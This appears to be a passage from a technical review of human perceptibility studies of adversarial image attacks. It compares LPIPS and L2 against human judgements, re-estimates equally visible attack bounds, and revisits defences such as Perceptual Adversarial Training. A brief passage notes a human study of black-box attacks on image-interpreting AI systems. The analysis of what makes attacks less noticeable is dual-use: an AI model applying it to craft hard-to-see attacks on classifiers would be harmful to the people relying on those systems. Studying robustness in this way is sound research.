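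A likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to changes that people can see. A network trained against noise learns to keep its output steady, and its internal activations probably become steadier too. The correlation falls when the network loses more sensitivity to some kinds of change than to others, because equally visible changes then no longer have similar distances. Halving every distance would leave the correlation the same.

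This is awkward for a defence that the paper itself introduces, Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT). PAT looks for the altered image that causes the largest error within an LPIPS bound, and trains the classifier on it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde x,x)\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)\Big]$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *θ* its adjustable parameters, *y* the correct label, and 𝓛 the loss, which is larger the worse the classifier does. In the self-bounded version, the classifier being trained also supplies the activations for the distance *d*, so every training step changes the distance too. The bound *ε* stays fixed, but the set of images within it changes. By the end of training, the distance has a correlation of only 0.62 with human judgements.

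The classifier produced by the externally bounded version is an equally poor backbone, at 0.61, so the drop doesn't come from a network measuring its own distances. The drop does no harm during externally bounded training, because a fixed AlexNet measures the distance instead.

The weaker correlation did not always lead to a weaker defence. In the published version of the paper, Laidlaw and colleagues report the share of images that each classifier labelled correctly under every one of several attacks, none of which was bounded by LPIPS. The self-bounded version scored higher on ImageNet-100 (32.5% against 25.5%) but lower on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories (21.9% against 27.8%). Training with a distance that matches human vision only loosely can still expose a classifier to a useful variety of changes.

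The choice of backbone matters far more when researchers test the finished classifier. In one test, the stronger of the two LPIPS-bounded attacks left a PAT-trained ResNet-50 with 39.6% accuracy when LPIPS used the classifier's own activations, and 4.2% when it used AlexNet's. The bound was 0.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, to allow for AlexNet's larger distances, though that rough conversion may not hold for an adversarially trained network. Part of the gap probably has the same cause as the Inception V3 problem in the experiment by Sen and colleagues. An attacker can't change a classifier's decision without changing its activations, so a limit on how much the activations change restricts the attack directly.

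Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet to measure distance during evaluation, so the measure is the same for every classifier. If each classifier measured distance itself, the bound would allow different changes for different classifiers.

The 2020 result also bears on later attempts to make LPIPS itself robust. *R-LPIPS* found that PAT-trained classifiers resist attacks bounded by ordinary LPIPS fairly well, but are highly vulnerable to attacks bounded by its robust version. The latter attacks may use subtle changes that LPIPS wrongly excludes, or they may use more visible changes, which would make them stronger without making them harder to see. The drop in accuracy fits both explanations, so choosing between them would require human judgements of the altered images.

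## The 2021 study: seven attacks and a same-or-different judgement

In the published version of *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (ICLR 2021), Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the forced choice with a same/different task. Participants only had to notice a difference between the images, without having to tell which was the original.

They also dropped the Fog, Snow, Gabor, Elastic and L1 noise attacks and two of the three JPEG attacks. That left five: L-infinity noise, L2 noise, a JPEG attack with an L-infinity limit, StAdv and ReColorAdv. They added two of their own, both bounded by LPIPS. Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) changes the image in steps and scales the change back whenever it exceeds the bound. Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) adds a penalty for exceeding the bound and raises it until the change is within the bound. They ran each of the seven attacks at three bounds,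 making 21 conditions.

### How the experiment worked

Participants on Mechanical Turk saw a photograph from ImageNet-100 and an altered version of it, in random order, for one second each with a 250-millisecond blank between them. They then judged whether the two images were the same or different. The perceptibility of a condition is the share of "different" answers.

Someone who could study the two images side by side would probably catch more.

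Given the false-alarm rate of 4.1% on sentinel pairs, even a condition with completely invisible changes would have a perceptibility of about 4%. A simple correction assumes that people who see nothing answer "different" at this rate:

$$p_{\text{seen}}=\frac{p-f}{1-f}$$

Here *p* is the perceptibility and *f* the false-alarm rate. The correction lowers a perceptibility of 39% to about 36%. It doesn't affect Pearson's correlation, because it applies the same linear function to every condition. Six of the 21 conditions had a perceptibility below 10%, so people rarely noticed a difference in them. The most visible condition reached 75%.

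Each attack targeted a classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to resist that attack. An attack on such a classifier can need more of the permitted change, which makes the test more demanding. The results are also specific to those classifiers, because the same attack at the same bound can produce a different pattern on another network, and people may find that pattern easier or harder to see.

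The paper reports a total of 14,000 answers on 2,800 image pairs, but it also reports about 1,000 answers per condition, which would make 21,000. The conference slides by Laidlaw and colleagues give 21,000. Two bounds per attack, with 1,000 answers and 200 pairs for each, would give exactly 14,000 answers and 2,800 pairs, so perhaps nobody updated the totals after adding a third bound. The difference hardly affects the results. If the true perceptibility of a condition is 40%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 independent answers and 1.9 with 667, the average per condition if the total was 14,000.

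### Correlations for LPIPS and L2

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS by averaging its distances over the image pairs in each condition and correlating the averages with perceptibility. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet as the backbone and slightly lower with ResNet-50. Their slides give a correlation of 0.88 for L2.

All of these correlations are at the condition level, and the 0.94 is for the version of LPIPS with equal weights and a square root. Many researchers use the version with learned weights instead, and its correlation on these images could be higher or lower.

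Squaring the correlations shows that a straight line accounts for about 88% of the variation in perceptibility with LPIPS and 77% with L2. The size of the errors is easier to picture in percentage points. The 21 perceptibilities have a standard deviation *s* of about 19 points, and the typical distance from the fitted line is

$$s\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

This gives about 7 points for LPIPS and 9 for L2. Using LPIPS to predict how often people notice an attack would typically give an error of about 7 points, even with a line fitted to these same data. Random variation in the answers explains little of that error, since it amounts to less than 2 points per condition.

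Laidlaw and colleagues also found that LPIPS correlates better with human judgements than L2 does, even when its backbone is an untrained network with random weights. They take this as good news for self-bounded PAT, because the distance is already useful early in training, before the classifier has learned much. The untrained network's correlation must fall between L2's 0.88 and AlexNet's 0.94, the highest of all the networks, so training on photographs can have added at most about 0.06.

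An untrained network can do this well because, like any LPIPS backbone, it compares small regions at several scales and normalises its responses. But its features are random and not tuned to fur, faces or sky. If such features beat L2 and come within 0.06 of the best backbone, the 21 conditions are a poor test of whether features learned from photographs resemble those that people use.

### How uncertain the correlations are

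With only 21 points, either correlation could easily have come out somewhat different. The standard way to calculate a confidence interval, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, first converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly constant:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For *n* = 21, the standard error on Fisher's z scale is about 0.24. The LPIPS correlation of 0.94 becomes 1.74 on this scale, with a 95% interval from 1.28 to 2.20. Converted back to correlations, the interval is about 0.86 to 0.98 for LPIPS and about 0.72 to 0.95 for L2.

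As in the 2020 study, these intervals are probably too narrow, because bounds of the same attack are not independent. At the extreme, if the three bounds of each attack together provide only as much information as one independent point, *n* is 7 and the intervals widen to 0.64–0.99 for LPIPS and 0.38–0.98 for L2. The correct widths are probably somewhere between the two calculations.

Both metrics were tested on the same conditions, so the overlap between their intervals again doesn't settle whether LPIPS is better than L2. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, accounts for this but also requires the correlation between the two metrics. If the average LPIPS and L2 distances have a correlation of 0.90, a gap as large as that between 0.94 and 0.88 would arise by chance about 11% of the time. If their correlation is 0.95, the figure drops to about 3%. Both percentages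 are probably too low, because they assume that the 21 conditions are independent. LPIPS did better in the study, but with so few attacks its advantage could be luck.

### Weak and strong versions of the same attack

Raising an attack's bound generally makes its perturbations more visible and increases their LPIPS and L2 distances. Much of a metric's correlation with human judgements can therefore come from separating weak versions of an attack from strong ones, as it could for SSIM in the study by Fezza and colleagues.

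Perceptibility rises with the bound for every attack. About 78% of the variation in the published perceptibilities is between different bounds of the same attack, and the other 22% is between the averages of the seven attacks.

In each attack, the medium bound is twice the small one, and the large bound is twice the medium one. Scoring every condition with a small bound as 1, every medium one as 2 and every large one as 4, without looking at any images, gives a correlation of 0.83 with perceptibility. L2 reaches 0.88 and LPIPS 0.94, so both improve on this crude score, but by much less than a comparison with zero would suggest.

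The crude score works only because the researchers chose bounds so that perturbations with the same label would be about equally visible. It would be useless for a new attack with an arbitrary bound, so it is not a rival to LPIPS. LPIPS is computed without the labels, and to reach 0.94 it has to put seven attacks with different units on roughly the same scale, which is a real achievement. But the study's design leaves fairly little variation for testing how exact that scale is.

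A third of the total squared variation in perceptibility also comes from one condition, ReColorAdv at its largest bound. Its perceptibility is 75%, while no other condition exceeds 51%. Any metric that gives this condition a large distance therefore has an advantage in matching the human judgements. L2 probably does, because a strong colour shift changes pixels all over the image.

Researchers who compare defences usually want to compare different attacks that are about equally visible. Across the seven medium bounds, the standard deviation of perceptibility is about 12 points, compared with 19 across all conditions. If the typical error of LPIPS is 7 points at medium bounds too, the expected correlation there is only about 0.8. LPIPS may be more accurate than that at these bounds, but the overall correlation of 0.94 isn't evidence that it is.

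### Which attacks lie off the line

Knowing which kinds of change LPIPS gets wrong would be useful. If warps were consistently more visible than their LPIPS distance suggests, for example, researchers could allow for that. The paper's appendix lists the perceptibility of every condition but not its average LPIPS distance, so readers can't use the appendix to work out how far each attack lies from the line.

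The two LPIPS-bounded attacks, PPGD and LPA, provide a partial answer. Both bound the distance measured with AlexNet, the same backbone that gave the correlation of 0.94. At a bound of 0.5, people judged 9% of PPGD pairs and 27% of LPA pairs to be different. If both attacks use the full bound, their average LPIPS distances are equal, so any line that predicts perceptibility from distance gives both the same value and misses at least one of them by 9 percentage points or more.

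LPA was also the more visible attack at the other two bounds. If the distances also match at those bounds, the difference in visibility between the two attacks accounts for at least two-fifths of LPIPS's squared error over all 21 conditions. A large part of the scatter would then come from LPIPS-bounded attacks rather than from warping or recolouring.

This depends on the attacks using the full bound, which is only an upper limit. Both attacks maximise a measure of the classifier's error that stops rising once the classifier is wrong by a set margin, so either may stop below the bound. Lower distances for PPGD would explain why people noticed it less. But at this bound PPGD fooled its classifier on only 69% of images, compared with 98% for LPA. An attack that hasn't succeeded can still increase the error, so it should continue until it reaches the bound. PPGD therefore seems unlikely to have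 stopped early more often.

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the set of images within an LPIPS bound "closely approximates" the set of changes people can't see. This claim is about individual images, so it holds only if the bound lets in few visible changes and excludes few invisible ones. A correlation between averages can't establish that. The LPA images at a bound of 0.5 all lie inside the proposed set, yet people saw a difference in about a quarter of the trials.

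### Why L2 did so much better than in 2020

Both metrics scored higher than in the June 2020 experiment, but L2 improved far more.

| | June 2020 version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which image is the original? | Are the two images the same? |
| Attacks | 14 | 7 |
| Conditions | 37 | 21 |
| Correlation for L2 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Highest correlation for LPIPS | 0.85 | 0.94 |

LPIPS's lead over L2 fell from 0.27 to 0.06. The formula for L2 is the same in both studies, so the change must come from the task, the images or both.

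The new task could have helped L2. A warp or colour shift with a large L2 distance can be noticeable even when people can't tell which image is the original, and it no longer gets a low score in that case.

The smaller set of attacks could have had the same effect. The Elastic attack, for example, can move many pixels and produce a large L2 distance while the picture still looks natural, and L1 noise can concentrate its changes in a few pixels. Each additional type of attack is another case where L2 may be on the wrong scale, and the second study left out seven of these attacks.

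The published results don't show whether the choice of attacks or the task better explains the improvement in L2's correlation. All seven attacks in the second study had also been in the first, so one could recalculate the 2020 correlation for those seven alone, but Laidlaw and colleagues don't report doing this. If L2's correlation rose to nearly 0.88, the choice of attacks would explain most of the improvement, and if it stayed near 0.58, the task would be the better explanation.

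The size of the correlation depends on what a study includes as well as on the metric, so 0.94 may not hold for a new kind of attack. In the 2020 experiment, which covered more kinds of change, the correlation for LPIPS was 0.85. That may be closer to what one should expect for an unfamiliar attack, although the forced-choice task probably lowered it somewhat. LPIPS beat L2 in both studies, which is better evidence for that ranking than either result alone, even though the same team ran both and used many of the same attacks.

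### A high correlation with the wrong levels

A metric's results can have a strong linear correlation with people's answers even when the metric is badly wrong about how often people would give a particular answer. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) provides an example, with human and LPIPS answers to the same questions.

They wanted to know whether images that look the same to a neural network also look the same to people. They started with an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until a network's second-to-last layer responded almost exactly as it did to a chosen photograph. If *g* is the network up to that layer and *x*ₜ the photograph, the procedure looks for an image *x* that minimises

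$$\frac{\|g(x_t)-g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x_t)\|_2}$$

Mechanical Turk workers then saw the finished image and chose whether it looked more like the photograph or the noise it had started from. Three workers completed each survey, which contained 100 images plus attention checks. Under LPIPS, the answer is whichever of the two is at the smaller distance from the finished image. Nanda and colleagues averaged the results of four versions of LPIPS, which used either AlexNet or VGG16 as the backbone, with or without learned weights.

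The table gives the share of finished images that people and LPIPS matched to the photograph. All the networks in it were adversarially trained.

| Photographs | Network whose response the image imitates | People | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 98.7% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 96.0% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | InceptionV3 | 82.0% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 38.8% | 4.0% |
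| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 99.5% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 95.5% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 93.2% | 53.4% |

On CIFAR-10, LPIPS ranks the four networks in the same order as people do. On ImageNet, it ranks VGG16 above ResNet50, and people do the opposite. That reversal means little, because the human scores are all above 93% and the LPIPS scores there vary by about 20 points between the four versions. Nanda and colleagues also tested networks without adversarial training. People and LPIPS almost always matched the images from these networks to the noise. Among these networks, people chose the photograph noticeably often only for DenseNet121, in 9.8% of cases, while LPIPS chose it in 0.1%.

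Nanda and colleagues conclude that LPIPS is a reliable substitute for human judgements because it ranks the networks in a similar order. That is reasonable for networks that differ as much as the CIFAR-10 ones, but the percentages from LPIPS can be far below those from people. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, people saw the photograph in 38.8% of the images, while the LPIPS figure was 4.0%. For the ImageNet networks, the LPIPS figures were 36 to 46 percentage points too low.

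These errors don't show in the correlation. Over all eight CIFAR-10 networks, four with adversarial training and four without, Pearson's correlation between the human and LPIPS scores is about 0.96. That is higher than the 0.94 in the study of adversarial perturbations, even though LPIPS understates the human score for VGG16 almost tenfold. The four networks without adversarial training score near zero on both measures and two of the others score near the top, and these two clusters largely determine the correlation.

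A second task suggests where some of the error comes from. Workers matched each finished image to one of three photographs, so random matching would be right about a third of the time. The starting noise was no longer an option. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, people were right in 55.4% of cases and LPIPS in 46.1%, a much smaller gap than before. Perhaps the finished images still contained fine speckle that people could ignore but that made them score as very similar to the noise under LPIPS. This can't be the whole explanation, because on ImageNet people still scored 92–99% and LPIPS only 65–71%.

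These images differ greatly from adversarial perturbations because they start as noise instead of a photograph, and people judge overall resemblance, not whether they can spot a faint change. The sizes of the errors therefore don't carry over to L-infinity noise or StAdv, but levels still need to be checked separately. A correlation of 0.94 is not enough to support a claim that people would notice an attack less than 10% of the time, because it doesn't establish how often people notice a change at a given LPIPS distance.

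Nanda and colleagues also used LPIPS to score images that their surveys had not covered. They searched for images that the network responded to as it did to the photograph, but that were as far from the photograph as possible in LPIPS distance. For the adversarially trained DenseNet121, LPIPS matched about 1% of these images to the photograph, compared with about 83% when the search did not try to increase LPIPS distance. The few examples they print look nothing like the photographs, so people may well see a difference. But no workers judged these images, and the low match rate is weak evidence of what people would see, because the search was designed to find large LPIPS distances.

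## Putting different attack bounds on one perceptibility scale

An attack usually fools a classifier more often when it is allowed to change the image more. Comparing noise with warping is therefore fair only if people notice the two changes about equally often. Otherwise, the more visible attack may look stronger just because its bound was looser, and a defence may look worse against warps than against noise just because its testers chose a large warp and faint noise.

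LPIPS could provide the common scale, but the 2021 study by Laidlaw and colleagues also allows a more direct approach that doesn't use a metric. People judged each attack at three bounds, so one can look for the bounds at which they noticed every attack equally often.

### How often people noticed each attack

The table gives each bound and, in brackets, the share of answers in which people judged the two images to be different. It leaves out the two attacks bounded by LPIPS. The L-infinity, L2 and JPEG bounds assume colour values from 0 to 255.

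| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise | 2 (7%) | 4 (11%) | 8 (39%) |
| L2 noise | 600 (8%) | 1,200 (12%) | 2,400 (51%) |
| JPEG | 0.0625 (6%) | 0.125 (16%) | 0.25 (51%) |
| StAdv (warping) | 0.025 (8%) | 0.05 (17%) | 0.1 (37%) |
| ReColorAdv (recolouring) | 0.03 (14%) | 0.06 (42%) | 0.12 (75%) |

The paper states that bounds with the same label have similar perceptibility. This is roughly true of the first four attacks, whose perceptibility ranges from 6% to 8% at the small bounds and from 11% to 17% at the medium ones. But people noticed ReColorAdv at its small bound about as often as they noticed the others at their medium bounds, and at its medium bound about as often as the others at their large ones. No other attack has a bound comparable to ReColorAdv's large one.

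In effect, the ReColorAdv labels are one step too low. If its 0.03 bound were labelled medium and its 0.06 bound large, the five attacks would range from 11% to 17% at medium and from 37% to 51% at large. With the published labels, they range from 11% to 42% at medium.

The mismatch may come from the June 2020 forced-choice experiment, whose task can give recolouring misleadingly low scores. If Laidlaw and colleagues used those scores to set the recolouring bounds, the bounds would allow changes that were too visible when people only had to notice a difference.

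### Finding equally visible bounds

To match the attacks more closely, one can estimate the bound at which people would notice each of them at the same rate, say 25%. The simplest method is to draw a straight line between the two measurements on either side of the target. If people noticed an attack at a rate of *p*₁ at bound *b*₁ and *p*₂ at bound *b*₂, the bound for a target rate *t* is

$$b=b_1+\frac{t-p_1}{p_2-p_1}\,(b_2-b_1)$$

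For L-infinity noise, the rate was 11% at a bound of 4 and 39% at a bound of 8. The target of 25% is exactly halfway between them, so the estimated bound is 6. The same calculation for the other attacks, and for two other targets, gives these estimates:

| Attack | 15% notice | 25% notice | 37% notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise | 4.6 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| L2 noise | 1,290 | 1,600 | 1,970 |
| JPEG | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.200 |
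| StAdv | 0.044 | 0.070 | 0.100 |
| ReColorAdv | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.055 |

Four of the attacks need a bound about 26% to 50% above their medium one to reach 25% perceptibility, while ReColorAdv needs one about 30% below its medium one. All five attacks can be matched only for targets between 14% and 37%, because ReColorAdv has no measurement below that range and StAdv has none above it.

The method assumes that visibility rises steadily between two measurements and that a straight line is close enough to the real curve. Visibility usually follows an S-shape, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off near 100%. Three points per attack are too few to determine the exact curve, but an S-shaped curve through the same pairs of points (a cumulative normal distribution in the logarithm of the bound) gives 25% bounds of 6.0, 1,600, 0.155, 0.068 and 0.041, almost the same as those from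 the straight lines.

Random variation in the answers matters somewhat more. With 1,000 independent answers per condition, the 95% interval is roughly 5.7 to 6.3 for L-infinity noise and 0.065 to 0.075 for StAdv. The true uncertainty is larger because several people judged each image pair and a different set of photographs could have been easier or harder.

The table also shows that the ratio between equally visible noise and warping bounds isn't constant. At the 15% target, a noise bound of 4.6 matches a warping bound of 0.044. Raising both by the same factor until the noise bound reaches 7.7 would give a warping bound of 0.075, but people noticed warps 37% of the time only when the bound reached 0.1. Researchers who match two attacks at one level of visibility therefore can't assume that the attacks will still match if both bounds are doubled.

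Laidlaw and colleagues also measured how far these five attacks moved images from their originals. L2 and L-infinity distances differed enormously between attacks, while LPIPS distances were much more alike. They take this as evidence that LPIPS gives similar distances to similarly visible attacks, which requires that people noticed the attacks about equally often. If the images came from the medium bounds, LPIPS gave similar distances to changes that people noticed 11% of the time and changes that they noticed 42% of the time, which would count against that interpretation.

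### Attack strength at equal visibility

Matching the bounds by perceptibility changes which attacks look strong. Laidlaw and colleagues report how often each attack succeeded against a classifier trained to resist it. The last column below gives the success rate at the bound where 25% would notice, estimated from their results with the straight-line method.

| Attack | Noticed at medium bound | Success at medium bound | Estimated success at 25% noticed |
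|---|---|---|---|
| L2 noise | 12% | 59.0% | 69% |
| L-infinity noise | 11% | 44.3% | 50% |
| StAdv | 17% | 34.7% | 43% |
| ReColorAdv | 42% | 30.8% | 21% |
| JPEG | 16% | 25.2% | 30% |

ReColorAdv looks slightly stronger than the JPEG attack at the medium bounds, but it is clearly weaker at equal visibility. L2 noise is the strongest of the five attacks in both comparisons, which agrees with the paper's conclusion about attack strength for a given perceptibility.

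These success rates include images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. The classifier trained against StAdv mislabels 22.9% of unaltered images, compared with 9.9% for the one trained against ReColorAdv. Subtracting these errors makes the effect of matching the attacks by perceptibility even clearer. At the medium bounds, ReColorAdv adds about 21 percentage points of error, StAdv 12 and JPEG 10. At bounds where 25% of people would notice the changes, StAdv adds about 20 points, JPEG 15 and ReColorAdv 11, which moves ReColorAdv from first to last.

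Each attack was tested on a different classifier, so even in these figures a low success rate can mean either that the attack is weak or that training against it works well.

### Accuracy against all five attacks together

Laidlaw and colleagues compare defences by union accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every attack. If *a*ₖ is the accuracy under attack *k*, the union accuracy *U* can't exceed the lowest of them:

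$$U\le \min_k a_k$$

A single bound that is too loose can therefore lower union accuracy, while average accuracy is less sensitive. If a looser recolouring bound lowers a classifier's accuracy under ReColorAdv by 10 percentage points, its average accuracy over five attacks falls by 2 points, but its union accuracy could fall by as much as 10.

The paper's ImageNet-100 classifiers were tested at the medium bounds, where recolouring was far more visible than the other changes. The table gives the results for three of them, one trained against L2 noise and two trained with PAT, the defence that uses LPIPS-bounded attacks.

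| Accuracy under attack | Trained against L2 noise | PAT, self-bounded | PAT, bounded by AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise | 46.1% | 45.0% | 46.8% |
| L2 noise | 41.0% | 37.7% | 41.0% |
| JPEG | 56.6% | 53.0% | 55.9% |
| StAdv | 22.8% | 51.3% | 39.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 31.2% | 45.1% | 40.8% |
| All five (union) | 12.3% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The loose ReColorAdv bound can't by itself explain why self-bounded PAT beats training against L2 noise. Tightening the bound would leave PAT's union accuracy at 32.5% or raise it, since the attacker would have fewer options. The L2-trained classifier's union accuracy could also rise, but not above 22.8%, which is its accuracy against StAdv alone.

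Matching all five attacks at 25% would also mean loosening the other four bounds, with effects that are harder to predict. L2 noise is the attack that most limits self-bounded PAT. Of the images this classifier gets right under L2 noise, it also gets about 86% right under all four other attacks, so loosening the L2 bound from 1,200 to 1,600 would probably lower its union accuracy noticeably. The L2-trained classifier would make more errors mainly because of stronger warps.

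Self-bounded PAT's 7-point lead over the AlexNet version is less secure. Self-bounded PAT does better against StAdv and ReColorAdv but worse against JPEG and both kinds of noise. Looser noise bounds and a tighter recolouring bound would both tend to favour the AlexNet version, while a looser warping bound would favour the self-bounded one. The paper gives accuracies for these classifiers only at the medium bounds, so its tables don't show which effect would be larger.

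Training bounds can distort comparisons in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version of PAT did better than the self-bounded one, but their training bounds were 1 and 0.5, measured with different networks. The average test attack exceeded the training bound by 13% for the AlexNet version and by 76% for the self-bounded one. When Laidlaw and colleagues lowered the AlexNet bound to 0.7 to make the two more comparable, its union accuracy dropped from 27.8% to 16.7%, below the self-bounded version's.

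Warping on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. The AlexNet version of PAT resisted StAdv better than a classifier trained specifically against it, with 65% accuracy compared to 54%. Doubling the bound used to train the StAdv classifier raised its accuracy to 76%. PAT's apparent advantage over specialised training had therefore depended on the size of the warps used in that training.

### Answers close to the false-alarm rate

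Matching bounds by human answers works badly for very faint changes. The false-alarm rate is 4.1%, so a detection rate of 6% or 7% consists mostly of false alarms. Correcting for them lowers the detection rate from 7% to about 3% for L-infinity noise at its small bound, and from 6% to about 2% for JPEG.

The correction hardly affects the higher rates, but it changes the comparison between faint attacks. ReColorAdv at its small bound goes from twice as visible as L-infinity noise to more than three times as visible. That ratio is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 5.1%, the corrected figure for L-infinity noise would be 2% instead of 3%, and the ratio would be nearly five.

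The differences among the other four small bounds, from 6% to 8%, are also about as large as chance alone would produce, so the data don't show which of those attacks is least visible. A target of 25% avoids most of these problems, since it corresponds to about 22% of viewers actually seeing a change.

But many researchers want attacks that people almost never notice. Bounds that match at 25% may not match at that lower level, because visibility may fall at different rates for different attacks as the bounds shrink. To find bounds that, say, only 1% of people notice, researchers would need many more answers for each attack and many more identical pairs to measure the false-alarm rate precisely.

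### Different images have different thresholds

A rate of 25% is an average over photographs, so it could mean that a quarter of viewers notice the change in every photograph, or that everyone notices it in a quarter of the photographs and nobody does in the rest.

Two attacks with equal averages can therefore be visible on different images. For example, noise may stand out in a picture of the sky, and a warp in a picture of a building. Bounds matched across the whole set would not make the two attacks equally visible in either picture.

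This matters more for union accuracy because it counts images one by one. Suppose an attack defeats a classifier on half of the images, and people notice the attack in half of the images. Its average visibility is 50% whether these are the same half, so that every success is visible, or opposite halves, so that every success is invisible. To tell these cases apart, one would have to calculate perceptibility separately for the successful attacks.

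Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, showed people only successful attacks. They also observed that perturbations seemed easier to see in brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin, which fits the idea that noise is more visible in smooth areas.

### Other viewing conditions, datasets and classifiers

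The matched bounds also depend on people seeing each image for only a second. Longer viewing would probably raise the rates, but perhaps not equally for every attack. More time might help someone find a small warp in one corner but not a colour shift across the whole picture, which may be visible at a glance or not at all. If so, bounds that match after one second of viewing wouldn't match after ten.

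Image size also matters. The same paper's CIFAR-10 tests used bounds of 8/255 for L-infinity noise and 1 for L2 noise, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and the original bounds for StAdv and ReColorAdv. Its human study used only ImageNet-100 photographs, so no one judged how visible perturbations at these bounds were on CIFAR-10 images, which are just 32 pixels wide.

Converting the L2 bounds to the same pixel scale doesn't solve this. The CIFAR-10 bound of 1 becomes 255 on the 0 to 255 scale, far below the 1,200 used for ImageNet-100. But a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values, so the bound allows a change of about 4.6 per value if spread evenly. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a bound of 1,200 allows only about 3.1 for each. Neither the total change nor the change per value shows how often people would notice the perturbation, particularly since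 a 32-pixel image usually has to be enlarged before anyone can study it.

The L-infinity bound of 8/255 is also the large bound in the ImageNet-100 study, where people noticed perturbations of that size 39% of the time. It is unknown whether people would notice them as often on CIFAR-10. The union accuracies on the two datasets therefore come from attacks that differ in visibility, as well as from different images.

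The matched bounds are also specific to the classifiers in the human study, each of which was trained against the attack it faced. The robustness tests used the same medium bounds against every classifier, including one with no adversarial training. An attack on an adversarially trained network may add visible structure to the image where an attack on an ordinary network would produce fine speckle.

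### The same pixel bound can look very different

Even among noise attacks, equal bounds don't guarantee equal visibility, as a face recognition study by Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues shows. They tested four attacks (NES, Bandits, SimBA and Square) on a system that checks whether two photographs show the same person. Each attack repeatedly changes a photograph, using the system's answers to guide the next change but no information about the system's internal workings.

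Workers on Mechanical Turk first saw an unaltered face and a heavily altered one. They then saw ten faces, some altered and some not, and marked each as altered, unaltered or impossible to tell. Eleven workers judged each face, and the researchers used the most common answer. The table gives the results when the setting that limits perturbation size was 16.

| Attack | Faces the majority judged correctly | Average L2 size of the change | Attack success |
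|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 55% | 4.4 | 80.0% |
| Bandits | 60% | 5.8 | 98.2% |
| NES | 64% | 5.4 | 95.6% |
| Square | 95% | 11.6 | 96.0% |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so people could barely detect three of the attacks but almost always answered correctly for Square. The accuracy figures include correct answers about unaltered faces, so they are not the rates at which people noticed a change.

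Majority voting also exaggerates differences between attacks. If all faces were equally hard and workers answered independently, a majority of eleven would be right 95% of the time when each worker was right about 73% of the time, and 60% of the time when each was right about 54% of the time. The 35-point gap between Square and Bandits in majority scores would then shrink to about 19 points for individual workers.

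The gap arises mainly because Square uses everything the bound allows, while the other attacks stop as soon as they succeed. Square's average change was about twice as large as theirs. The comparison with SimBA is less direct because the number of attempts limits the size of its changes, and that number had to be adjusted to match the setting.

Square was not easier to see than NES when the actual sizes of their changes were similar. At a setting of 14, Square's changes had an average L2 size of 10.0, and people judged 60% of faces correctly. NES needed a setting of 50 to reach 9.1, and people then judged 82% correctly. Square's scores are erratic, at 71% for a setting of 12 and 60% for 14, so this doesn't prove that Square is harder to see. It does suggest that reporting the actual size of each attack's changes would remove much of the unfairness in comparing nominal bounds.

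Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that L2 size and a dissimilarity score based on SSIM don't follow human perception linearly. But their published averages support L2 more than this conclusion suggests. Over all 24 combinations of attack and setting, the correlation between average L2 size and human accuracy is about 0.89. Without the Square attack, whose changes were mostly much larger than the others', it drops to about 0.72. All four attacks add noise to pixels, the kind of change that suits L2 best. The two metrics also rose almost in step, so their agreement adds little evidence that either matches human vision.

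The attacks in the face study used their bounds differently, and the same bound can also give very different results when the task changes. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* surveyed 330 people on L-infinity noise in photographs of birds. People rarely noticed the noise at 1/255 or 2/255, but a majority recognised that the image was perturbed at 4/255, and more than 80% did at 8/255. For the same kind of noise, Laidlaw and colleagues found rates of 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255.

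Half of the people in the bird study could detect the noise at 4/255 or below, while fewer than half in the 2021 study could see it even at 8/255. The bounds at which half of viewers notice the noise therefore differ by more than a factor of two.

Participants in the bird study had no original image to compare with, which should have made the task harder. But they had seen examples of the noise beforehand, and the large share of perturbed images could have encouraged them to answer "perturbed" when in doubt. That bias can't explain the whole result, because the same people usually missed the faintest noise. The photographs and the attacked classifiers also differed between the two studies, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributed.

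The bird study concludes that 8/255 may be too visible for a truly successful attack and robustness to smaller perturbations deserves more attention. That conclusion is reasonable for people who know what adversarial noise looks like, but an untrained viewer glancing at an image online with no reason to be suspicious might miss much more.

A more recent comparison supports the same conclusion. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ran a human study of attacks on AI systems that interpret images, with a default L-infinity bound of 16/255. They report that their attack looked about as good to people as the earlier attack it builds on, and better than the others they compared. If the bound alone determined how visible the changes were, the attacks would have looked equally good. They describe the study as small,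 so it adds only modest support.

### Borrowed LPIPS thresholds

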